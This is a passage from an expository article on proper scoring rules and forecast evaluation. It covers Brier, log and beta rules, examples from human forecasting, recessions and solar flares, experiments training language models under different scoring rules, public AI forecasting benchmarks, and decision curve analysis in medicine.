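The beta rule puts most of its weight on low thresholds, so it heavily penalizes a low probability for an event that happens and only lightly penalizes false alarms. On this site, a yes meant that something had changed, such as a leader losing office. Merkle and Steyvers infer that the average forecast was good at predicting that things would stay the same but gave some of the changes too low a probability. Individuals predicted change more often, so they avoided the heaviest penalties more often.

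The benefit of averaging forecasts also depends on the shape of the rule's loss curve. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) uses Jensen's inequality to explain why averaging usually helps. If the loss curve bends upwards, as the Brier and log curves do, the loss of an average forecast is lower than the average of the individual losses. But under this beta rule, the loss curve for an event that does not happen bends upwards only up to a forecast of about 0.14. Above that it flattens out, and the loss hardly changes between 0.7 and 1.

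Suppose two people forecast two events, and neither event happens. One person gives probabilities of 0.1 and then 0.9, and the other gives 0.9 and then 0.1, so the average of their forecasts is 0.5 for each event.

| Rule | Each person's average loss | Loss of the average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Beta (α = 0.4, β = 3.45) | 0.085 | 0.124 |

Averaging helps under the Brier score because that score penalizes an error of 0.9 far more than an error of 0.5. The beta rule penalizes the larger error only slightly more, so being badly wrong once and nearly right once scores better than being moderately wrong twice.

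Merkle and Steyvers looked for a rule that would make the effect disappear, and they do not recommend the one they found. Like the rule with α = 30 and β = 90, it is practically non-strict, and they note that the effect might be more robust if evaluators excluded such rules. The result therefore shows how much freedom evaluators have in choosing a proper rule, but not that a sensible evaluator would have rejected the wisdom of crowds.

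### Fixing the relative cost of errors

Merkle and Steyvers found more stable results when they fixed the cost parameter α/(α + β), which is the mean of the rule's weight function, and varied α. With the parameter fixed between 0.2 and 0.8, the share of individuals beaten by the average forecast changed little. When α equaled β (a parameter of 0.5), the share stayed just above 80%. The results varied more when the parameter was close to 0 or 1. The rule that nearly eliminated the wisdom-of-crowds effect has a cost parameter of about 0.10.

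They therefore suggest choosing the cost parameter first, to suit the people who will use the forecasts, and then trying a few values of α + β. A larger sum suits an evaluator who is more certain about the cost. In their experience, rules with sums above about 100 tend to give similar conclusions.

The evidence for this advice is weaker when it comes to ranking the ten forecasters. Merkle and Steyvers plotted each rule's rank correlation with the Brier score and found that rules with the same cost parameter had similar correlations. But two rankings can be equally similar to a third without being similar to each other. The plot also leaves out the log score, because the smallest α it covers is 0.5. The log and Brier scores both treat false alarms and misses symmetrically, yet they produced the most striking disagreement in the study. Fixing the relative cost of errors doesn't determine how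 much weight to give thresholds near 0 and 1.

The same pattern doesn't hold in every family of rules. Merkle and Steyvers repeated the comparison with two other families, which both measure forecasts against a baseline probability. In the pseudospherical family, which includes the spherical score, rankings were again fairly stable with the baseline fixed. In the power family, which includes the Brier score, the baseline affected rankings less than a second parameter that controls how much the rule emphasizes extreme forecasts.

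### US recessions

Dominance occurs in real records. For example, Ehm and colleagues compared the probabilities that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters gave for US output shrinking in the current quarter with those from a probit model, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. The model used only the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the professionals had the lower curve at every threshold.

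The professionals tended to give higher probabilities than the model during recessions and lower ones the rest of the time. A forecaster who was always more pessimistic than the model would have scored better in recessions and worse in other quarters, and the curves could easily have crossed.

The professionals also had more information, because they could follow news and statistics released during the quarter, which the model did not use. This is close to the situation in which theory guarantees dominance, although nobody would claim that the professionals' forecasts were ideal. Ehm and colleagues point out that the professionals' advantage depends on how far ahead they were forecasting. News from the current quarter matters less for forecasts several quarters ahead, and earlier work by Rudebusch and Williams found that the model does relatively better at those horizons.

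*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* also shows how quickly the professionals' skill fades. The comparison covers 61 quarters with both a survey average and a forecast from one frequent participant, number 65. Always stating the overall frequency of recessions would have given a Brier score of 0.177.

| Forecast made | Survey average | Participant 65 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter ahead | 0.118 | 0.143 |
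| Two quarters ahead | 0.144 | 0.207 |
| Four quarters ahead | 0.177 | 0.212 |

Four quarters ahead, the survey average was no better than the constant forecast. The professionals dominated the model on current-quarter forecasts, so relying on that result to choose a forecaster for the year ahead would be a mistake.

### Solar flares

Solar flares can disrupt communications on Earth, and several agencies issue daily probabilities for them. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* compares forecasts of whether a flare of at least class C1.0, a fairly common size, would occur the next day. The comparison covers 577 days in 2016 and 2017, and such flares occurred on 30% of them. The table gives the results for four of the nine forecasting systems.

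| System | Source | Brier | Log | Share of wrong calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.449 | 0.205 |
| SIDC | Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.515 | 0.263 |
| ASSA | Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | infinite | 0.273 |
| MCSTAT | Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.587 | 0.275 |

NOAA dominates ASSA and has a lower curve than SIDC at nearly every threshold. The ASSA and MCSTAT curves cross, with MCSTAT better at thresholds up to about 0.30 and ASSA better above 0.50. ASSA has the better Brier score, but MCSTAT has the better log score.

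The split into miscalibration and discrimination suggests why. ASSA's probabilities are close to the observed frequencies, but they don't separate flare days from quiet days very well. MCSTAT separates them better, but its probabilities are too high. Someone with a high threshold who follows MCSTAT therefore acts on too many quiet days. The Brier score shows the trade-off:

| System | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
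|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSA | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.211 | 0.184 |
| MCSTAT | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

If each system's probabilities were corrected to remove the miscalibration, MCSTAT's Brier score would be 0.159 and ASSA's 0.176, which reverses their order. MCSTAT would also have a better log score and a smaller share of wrong calls. Its ROC curve lies above ASSA's after the correction, so with calibrated forecasts it would do at least as well as ASSA under every proper scoring rule on this record. The two rules therefore disagree because MCSTAT overstates the chance of a flare, which a user with enough past data could largely correct.

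A second, cruder reason for the disagreement is ASSA's infinite log score. Giving a probability of 0 to the actual outcome on just one day is enough to rank it behind every system with a finite log score, however well it did on the other 576 days.

The contrast is sharper in a separate comparison of 17 systems on stronger flares, of at least class M1.0, which occurred on only 3.5% of the 431 days. NICT, one of the systems, had by far the best Brier score and did best at most thresholds. But it gave only probabilities of 0 or 1, and some of those forecasts were wrong, so its log score was infinite. Most of the 17 systems had a worse log score than a constant forecast of the overall frequency. NOAA did well under both the Brier score and the log score.

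### Telling disagreement from noise

When two scoring rules rank forecasters differently on a finished record, the disagreement may not recur on new questions. If two forecasters are nearly equal in skill, luck largely determines which one ranks higher under each rule, so the rules may disagree by chance.

MacKay gives a simple way to judge how much of a gap in Brier scores could be luck. On one question, the gap between two forecasters who say f and g is

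(f − y)² − (g − y)² = (f − g)(f + g − 2y).

Only the outcome y is random here, and its variance is at most 1/4, so the variance of the gap is at most (f − g)². Averaged over N independent questions, the gap has a standard deviation of at most d/√N, where d is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two forecasts. If d is 0.1 and N is 100, this limit is 0.01, so a gap above 0.02 is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

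MacKay applied this reasoning to a World Cup forecasting tournament he had won at the University of York in 2010. His margin over 64 matches was 0.002. By his rule of thumb, the winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin is more than 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

For the artificial version of Merkle and Steyvers's ten forecasters, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of at most 0.085 for the 0.07 gap between Forecasters 3 and 1, who rank 1st and 3rd under the Brier score. The gap between 1st and last is 0.22, with a standard deviation of at most 0.10. The record is long enough to distinguish the best forecaster from the worst, but not to rank those in between reliably. The comparison at high thresholds is even less certain because only three of the events happened. Merkle and Steyvers caution that they had only ten forecasters and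 that the correlations might change less in a larger group.

Curves can also cross by chance in a short record. Ehm and colleagues compared US inflation forecasts from a survey of professionals and a survey of consumers over 129 quarters. These forecasts are quantities, so the diagram's thresholds are inflation rates. The professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, and the curves crossed prominently. But the confidence band for the difference included zero at every threshold, so the record gives little reason to expect the same crossing in future. In the recession comparison, the band excluded zero at low thresholds, so the evidence for the professionals' lead is firmer there than at high thresholds.

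Curves can also cross for reasons other than noise. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), which covers insurance pricing models, says that neither of two roughly equally accurate models should be expected to dominate the other. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) points out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

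The solar flare record shows signs of both noise and real disagreement. The Brier scores of ASSA and MCSTAT differ by 0.009. If their forecasts typically differed by 0.2, the standard deviation of that gap over 577 independent days could be as large as 0.008, so the order under the Brier score could easily be luck. The difference in their shares of wrong calls amounts to about one day. The evidence that the curves really cross is stronger, because MCSTAT's miscalibration is larger than chance would readily explain, and overstated probabilities do the most harm to users with high thresholds.

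## Language-model forecasters: a training experiment and public benchmarks

With human forecasters, a scoring rule mostly grades forecasts that already exist. Developers can also train a language model to score well under a chosen rule, so the rule may change the model's forecasts. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* by training copies of one model with five strictly proper rules.

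### One model, five rewards

The model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers trained each copy on the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether the US would lift its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. For each question, they gave the model summaries of news from before a cutoff date and scored its probability against the known outcome. They then tested every copy on 965 new questions, collecting five forecasts per question.

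The five rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two from the beta family. Beta(2,8), with α = 2 and β = 8, puts about 70% of its weight on thresholds below 0.25, while Beta(8,8) puts about 97% on thresholds between 0.25 and 0.75.

Turtel and colleagues graded each copy under all five rules. These are the average losses, including those of the model before training:

| Trained with | Log | Brier | Spherical | Beta(2,8) | Beta(8,8) |
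|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.1835 | 0.0993 | 0.1093 |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.1823 | 0.0996 | 0.1078 |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.1856 | 0.1017 | 0.1094 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.1859 | 0.1003 | 0.1107 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.1902 | 0.1093 | 0.1113 |
| Untrained | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.2097 | 0.1067 | 0.1297 |

The log-trained model has the best log score and the Brier-trained model has the best Brier score. Of the 15 pairs in the table, only this one changes order between the two scores.

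Training a model on a scoring rule did not reliably make it the best model under that rule. The spherical-trained model came third on the spherical score, and the Beta(8,8)-trained model came last of the five trained models on the Beta(8,8) score.

Turtel and colleagues did not plot Murphy diagrams, but the table shows that some of the curves would cross. The log-trained model beats the Brier-trained one under the log and Beta(2,8) scores and loses under the other three, so neither can be better at every threshold. The curves for the Beta(8,8)-trained model and the untrained model would also cross. Training with Beta(8,8) improved four of the five scores but made the Beta(2,8) score worse, so some users, probably those with low thresholds, would have done better with the untrained model.

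### Similar scores, different errors

The models also differed in calibration and discrimination. Turtel and colleagues measured calibration error by sorting the forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and averaging the gaps between each bin's mean forecast and its observed frequency. They measured discrimination by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

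They also estimated why each model's Brier score improved, using a method that Satopää and colleagues published in 2021. It divides the improvement into three parts:

- *bias*, from forecasts that are too high or too low on the whole;
- *information*, from variation in the forecasts that tracks what happens;
- *noise*, from variation that doesn't.

The last three columns give each part as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. Positive numbers are improvements.

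| Trained with | Calibration error | AUC | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |
| Untrained | 0.110 | 0.725 | | | |

The log-trained and Brier-trained models both improved by about 10% in total. Both improved mostly by reducing bias, but the log-trained model gained more from steadier forecasts, while the Brier-trained model gained more from better use of the news.

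This matters to anyone who can ask a model the same question several times, because combining the answers removes some of the noise. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of the five forecasts, the Brier-trained model's Brier score improved from 0.1648 to 0.1610. The log-trained model, which had less noise to remove, improved from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model of the forecasts, and their totals differ from the observed improvements by one or two percentage points.

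### How rules with the same best answer train different models

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training with any strictly proper rule would lead to the true probabilities. Real training stops long before that point, so the choice of rule affects what the model learns.

Turtel and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning called Dr. GRPO. For each question, the model writes eight answers, each ending in a probability. The training program scores each answer and subtracts the group's average score. It then adjusts the model to make better-than-average answers more likely and the others less likely. The adjustment therefore depends on how much the scoring rule's scores differ between forecasts of the same event.

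Suppose three of the forecasts are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, and the event happens. This is how much the loss falls from each forecast to the next:

| Rule | From 0.02 to 0.10 | From 0.10 to 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| Brier | 0.150 | 0.320 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00003 | 0.037 |

Under the log score, moving from 0.02 to 0.10 changes the score more than moving from 0.10 to 0.30, so the training mainly discourages extreme forecasts. Under the Brier score, the second move changes the score twice as much as the first. Beta(8,8) scores 0.10 barely better than 0.02, which may be why the model trained with it had the worst calibration error of the five.

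Like the simple models Buja and colleagues had in mind, a language model that can't get every probability right has to make some errors to avoid others, and the scoring rule determines which errors are most worth avoiding.

The more common version of the training method, GRPO, also divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues left out this step because it would have changed the relative weight of the questions, which the scoring rule is supposed to determine. They also left out the usual penalty for moving far from the original model, because training would then have traded accuracy against similarity to that model.

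The comparison still doesn't fully isolate the effect of the scoring rule. All five copies used the same learning rate and other settings, which may have suited some rules better than others. The copies also ended up writing answers of very different lengths, so some used more computation than others. The average answer ranged from 363 tokens (word fragments) for the spherical-trained model to 2,692 for the Beta(8,8)-trained one.

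### Could the differences be luck?

The Brier scores of the log-trained and Brier-trained models differ by 0.0005. If the two models' forecasts typically differed by 0.1, MacKay's formula would give this gap a standard deviation of up to 0.003 over 965 independent questions, which is six times the gap.

The disagreement also depends on how the forecasts are combined. The main results average the losses of all five forecasts per question. When the median of the five is scored instead, the Brier-trained model beats the log-trained model under all five scoring rules. When only one forecast per question is used, the Brier-trained model beats the log-trained model under the Brier and log scores, but the Beta(2,8)-trained model beats both models under each of those scores.

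The main comparison used one training run per rule. A rerun with different random choices can produce a different model, so Turtel and colleagues trained three more copies with the log score and three with the Brier score. Each row lists its runs in the same order in both columns.

| Trained with | Brier scores of the three runs | Log scores of the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.5096, 0.5099, 0.5184 |
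| Brier | 0.1635, 0.1669, 0.1682 | 0.5195, 0.5268, 0.5263 |

The Brier-trained runs differ from one another by up to 0.0047 on the Brier score, about nine times the gap in the main comparison. The log-trained runs have the better average on both scores, so the result that each model wins under the rule it was trained on does not hold on average.

The part of this claim about log scores has more support. Every one of the three log-trained runs has a better log score than any of the three Brier-trained runs. If the training rule made no difference, the chance of this result would be one in twenty.

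The Brier-trained runs again gained more from information, and the log-trained runs again did better on bias and noise. Both groups had the same average AUC, which is possible because noise can cancel the benefit of extra information. Turtel and colleagues didn't repeat the spherical or beta training, so the order of those three models is based on one run each.

### Which rule the benchmarks use

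Public benchmarks of AI forecasters mostly rank systems by the Brier score, or by a quantity that puts them in the same order.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses two kinds of question. Market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and a program generates dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics. Its main number is the *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

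Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

Always forecasting 0.5 scores 50% on the index, and perfect foresight scores 100%. Since the institute takes the square root after averaging over all questions, the ranking is the same as under the Brier score. The index isn't strictly proper, as readers pointed out after Kučinskas and colleagues first described it that way. With a single question, it scores forecasts by their absolute difference from the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The incentive to exaggerate is already small with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench uses hundreds.

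The choice of scale did affect the projected date at which the best models would match *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. When the institute extended a straight line through the models' Brier scores, the projected date was March 2027. When it used the same results on the Brier Index, the date was May 2027.

Both dates proved too late. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, the highest-ranked of these. That system was also ahead of the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first named AI system the institute had seen do this.

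The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the comparison is therefore an extrapolation. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

### Adjusting for difficulty

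The comparison across years depends on adjusting for question difficulty. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) describes the standard approach. An evaluator treats each loss as the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question, estimates all the numbers together, and ranks the forecasters by theirs.

A question's estimated difficulty depends on the scoring rule. Suppose every forecaster gives a probability of 0.02 to one event and 0.20 to another, and both happen. The penalty for the first forecast is 1.5 times the penalty for the second under the Brier score and 2.4 times under the log score. A system that faced the first question would therefore get a different adjustment for difficulty under each rule.

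Adjusted numbers can also be hard to compare over time. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's market questions, found that the superforecasters' adjusted score had stayed the same since July 2024, but their published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the reference value used to convert scores to the published scale had changed.

Another way to allow for difficulty is to compare each forecast with the market price. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) proposes an Alpha Score, the market's Brier score minus the agent's. It shows whether an agent beat the market, but it can't change the ranking of agents that answer the same questions, because it subtracts each agent's score from the same number. Vaticinus Research, whose authors build forecasting systems, found that the rankings by Brier score and by advantage over the market were identical in each of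 25 ForecastBench rounds.

In the July 2024 round, the market price had a better Brier score on the market questions than all 130 model configurations. Fourteen of the top 15 configurations had that price in their prompts. A good Brier score on market questions may therefore mainly show that a system stayed close to the price. *The Copier Line* later found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

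### Metaculus's contests

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a leaderboard and tournaments. For the leaderboard, its *FutureEval* gives major models the same prompt on most of the site's open questions. In the tournaments, developers enter bots they built themselves, which may search for news or combine several models. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the tournaments use a *Peer score*, which compares forecasters with one another to adjust for differences in question difficulty. The leaderboard uses its own scoring method, which Metaculus says it designed to track AI and professional forecasters over time.

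In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions for comparison with the ten best bots.

AI systems have also entered the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 33rd of 1,130 forecasters in the spring 2026 Cup. The bot also ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters with high participation, so nearly everyone it beat had answered fewer questions.

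### Pairs that change places

Few benchmark reports give both Brier and log results for the same systems. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does so for 12 models on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Each model forecast every event on several past dates and, for each forecast, could use only news published by that date. The researchers ran the test without research tools, with them, and with both tools and a notebook that the model could carry from one date to the next.

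Most of the events had more than two possible outcomes, so the Brier score sums the squared errors over all outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. The log result is each model's log loss minus the market's, with a floor of 0.001 on the probabilities. Since every model answered the same questions, the scores needed no adjustment for difficulty.

Twelve models make 66 pairs, or 198 comparisons over the three versions. The order under the two scores differs in seven of them. The first model in each pair below has the better Brier score and the second has the better log score:

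| Version | Pair | Brier | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b | 0.882, 0.896 | 1.516, 1.378 |
| No tools | MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5 | 0.758, 0.759 | 0.797, 0.796 |
| No tools | MiniMax M2.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.758, 0.762 | 0.797, 0.788 |
| No tools | Qwen3.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.759, 0.762 | 0.796, 0.788 |
| Tools | Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b | 0.695, 0.699 | 0.743, 0.594 |
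| Tools and notebook | Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b | 0.688, 0.696 | 0.720, 0.584 |
| Tools and notebook | Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5 | 0.643, 0.658 | 0.441, 0.439 |

Most of these gaps are too small to mean much, because Brier scores often varied by 0.005 or more between repeated runs of the same model.

Nemotron 3 Super and gpt-oss-120b are the exception, because the Brier and log scores rank them in opposite orders in all three versions and their log scores are far apart. Nemotron probably gave very low probabilities to the actual outcome more often. Its lead on the Brier score is less certain. Ye and colleagues replaced unusable answers with equal probabilities for every outcome. In the version without tools, this replacement scored better than either model's average forecast, and they used it for 9% of Nemotron's forecasts and none of gpt-oss-120b's. If the failures were spread evenly over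 the questions, Nemotron's own forecasts would have averaged a Brier score of about 0.893, almost the same as gpt-oss-120b's 0.896.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best Brier and log scores in every version. Its best Brier score was 0.546, worse than the market's 0.498. But GPT-5.5 got the most answers right in the version with tools but no notebook. The outcome it rated most likely was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 56.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

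The rank correlation between the Brier and log results was above 0.96 in all three versions, compared with 0.15 for Merkle and Steyvers's ten human forecasters. The models in *Forecast-Dojo* differ widely in ability, and each average covers about 3,200 forecasts, so a few large errors can't move a model from third place to last. However, the Brier and log results don't cover exactly the same forecasts, because Ye and colleagues could not calculate the log comparison when a market price was missing.

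### Ranking by betting return

Prophet Arena, another benchmark, also ranks models by how well a gambler would do by betting on their forecasts. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) report results for 23 model configurations and the market price. They used 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi that had resolved by October 11, 2025, about three-quarters of them sports events. They averaged the Brier score within each event first, so that events with many questions would not dominate, and left out forecasts from the last three hours before an event resolved.

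For the betting return, they imagined someone who stakes $1 on every question, on yes if the model's probability is above the market price and on no otherwise. These are some of the results, with ranks out of 24:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank | Average return on $1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 1 | $0.943 | 6 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 0.188 | 4 | $0.869 | 19 |
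| o3 | 0.188 | 5 | $0.959 | 5 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 6 | $0.864 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | $0.982 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | $0.970 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | $0.884 | 14 |

The rank correlation between the two measures is only about 0.17, and every forecaster lost money on average.

Yang and colleagues give an example of how the Brier score and betting returns can disagree. An event has a true probability of 0.6, and the market price is 0.5. One model forecasts 0.45 and another forecasts 0.9. The first is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33. But its forecast is below the market price, so it favors betting against the event, and a $1 bet returns $0.80 on average. The second model's forecast favors betting on the event, which returns $1.20 on average.

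The betting return fits into the theory of decision thresholds. If the price of a yes contract is q, a dollar buys 1/q contracts that each pay $1 if the event happens. A gambler who wrongly bets on no therefore misses out on 1/q, and one who wrongly bets on yes misses out on 1/(1 − q). These amounts are

1/q = (1 − q) × 1/(q(1 − q))

1/(1 − q) = q × 1/(q(1 − q)).

The first factor in each line is the elementary score for a threshold of q. It is the loss for a miss in the first line and the loss for a false alarm in the second. The return therefore ranks forecasters by a proper score, although not a strictly proper one. It evaluates each forecast at a single threshold, the market price, while the Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight.

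Models in Prophet Arena have access to the market price. Vaticinus Research found that all 17 base models it tested on ForecastBench made forecasts closer to the market price when they were shown it. Small differences between the forecast and the price hardly affect the Brier score, but every bet depends on them.

The second factor, 1/(q(1 − q)), is the log score's weight function. It is very large for prices near 0 or 1, so a few winning long shots can decide the ranking. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.1's return is 9 cents either way, a range that includes the returns of about half of the other forecasters. When Yang and colleagues divided the average gain or loss by its variability, a standard adjustment for risk, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 1st to 14th.

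A more cautious gambler could split each dollar according to the forecast, putting p on yes and 1 − p on no. Yang and colleagues show that this is the best strategy for someone who values money by its logarithm. If the market's price for yes is q, the dollar becomes p/q if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't, so its average logarithm is the market's log loss minus the forecaster's. Ranking models by this average gives the same order as ranking them by the log score.

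The two gamblers can prefer different forecasters. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, one forecaster always says 0 or 1 and is occasionally wrong. If it is wrong once in a hundred forecasts, its Brier score is 0.01. The other is perfectly calibrated but often says 2/3, and its Brier score is 0.167. Following the first forecaster earns more on average, but a gambler who splits the stake according to its forecasts bets everything on one side each time and will eventually lose it all.

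Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that trading profits depend on timing, bet size and the trader's appetite for risk as well as on the forecasts. They cite Prediction Arena, in which six leading models traded real money for 57 days. Every model lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, but the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%, so the choice of platform evidently had a large effect on the results.

### Most questions resolve no

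Questions about the news often ask whether something will change by a deadline, and usually it doesn't. Only 28.5% of the test questions in Turtel and colleagues' experiment resolved yes. Someone who gave every question a probability of 0.285 would have had a Brier score of 0.204. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, a constant forecast of this kind scored 0.216 on recent questions, and four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192.

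Many forecasts are therefore low, and the five trained models in Turtel and colleagues' experiment gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. The rules' weights differ greatly in this range. For example, the log score gives a threshold of 0.05 about five times as much weight as one of 0.5, while the Brier score weights them equally.

Suppose a benchmark includes a group of questions on which the true probability is 0.02. One system says 0.001 and another says 0.04. These are their extra expected losses compared with the truth:

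| Rule | System that says 0.001 | System that says 0.04 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.00036 | 0.00040 | 0.001 |
| Log | 0.041 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

The system that treats a one-in-fifty event as a one-in-a-thousand event gets a slightly better Brier score than the other system but a much worse log score. If these questions made up 15% of the benchmark, they would create a log-score gap as large as the one between Turtel and colleagues' log-trained and Brier-trained models, but a Brier-score gap of less than 0.00001.

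The result under the log score also depends on the probability floor, which removes the users with the lowest thresholds from the average. Turtel et al. and Ye et al. both set the floor at 0.001. With a floor of 0.01, the first system's extra loss would fall to 0.004, and that system would score better under both rules.

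## Medicine and weather: cases where the better model depends on the action threshold

Doctors and weather services often know their users' approximate decision thresholds, but the designers of AI benchmarks seldom do. Few doctors would wait until cancer was more likely than not before ordering a biopsy, so they gain little from a model that separates risks of 60% from risks of 80%. Researchers in both fields compare forecasts at the thresholds people act on, and the resulting ranking is sometimes the reverse of the one from a general-purpose score.

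### Net benefit and decision curves

The usual tool in medicine is *decision curve analysis*, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain that it compares models across a range of decision thresholds. Someone who treats at a risk of 5% or more is implying that an untreated case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The method uses those odds to put both kinds of error on one scale:

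net benefit = share of patients rightly treated − share treated unnecessarily × θ/(1 − θ).

Both shares are out of all patients, so a net benefit of 0.17 is equivalent to treating 17 sick patients out of every 100 patients and no healthy ones.

A *decision curve* plots a model's net benefit against the threshold, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. The model is worth using only at thresholds where it beats both. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, stress that researchers can draw the curve from an ordinary data set, without the detailed information on costs and preferences that a full decision analysis requires.

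### When the Brier score favours the wrong test

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that the less useful test can have the better Brier score in ordinary clinical situations. In their main example, a surgeon must decide whether to remove the lymph nodes near a tumour. Removing them is relatively harmless, but missing cancer that has spread there leads to a recurrence. The cancer has spread to the nodes in 20% of patients. A sensitive test detects 95% of these cases but gives false positives for half of the patients whose cancer hasn't spread. A more specific test gives false positives for only 5% of those patients, but it detects only 50% of the cases.

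| Strategy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Out of 100 patients, the sensitive test leads to 19 necessary operations and 40 unnecessary ones. At a threshold of 5%, its net benefit is 0.19 − 0.40/19 = 0.169. The specific test leads to 10 necessary operations and 4 unnecessary ones, for a net benefit of 0.098. In the table's Brier scores, a positive result is a forecast of 1 and a negative result is a forecast of 0, so each score equals the test's share of wrong results. The specific test is wrong less often because most patients are healthy.

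Forecasts of 0 and 1 are more certain than either test justifies. Assel and colleagues therefore also replaced each result with the frequency of disease among patients with that result. These frequencies are 32% after a positive result and 2% after a negative one for the sensitive test, and 71% and 12% for the specific test. The Brier scores improve to 0.139 for the sensitive test and 0.117 for the specific test, so the specific test still scores better.

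With these probabilities, the elementary scores show that the sensitive test is better for thresholds between about 2% and 20%, and the specific test is better from there to 71%. The lower range adds 0.007 to the Brier comparison in favour of the sensitive test, and the higher range adds 0.028 in favour of the specific test. The Brier score therefore favours the specific test, but part of that advantage comes from thresholds such as 50%, which no surgeon in this example would have.

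The corrected probabilities also make the specific test look less harmful. A surgeon with a 5% threshold who knew that 12% of patients with a negative result had the disease would operate on those patients too. The net benefit would then be 0.158, the same as for treating everyone and still below the sensitive test's 0.169.

A similar problem arises when two models are miscalibrated in opposite directions. Assel and colleagues made two versions of a calibrated risk model, one with its log-odds shifted up by 1 and the other with them shifted down by 1. A patient with a true risk of 10% gets a forecast of about 23% from the first version and 4% from the second. The version that understates risk has the better Brier score (0.154 against 0.171), but the version that overstates it has the higher net benefit at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20% (0.158 against 0.148 at 5%).

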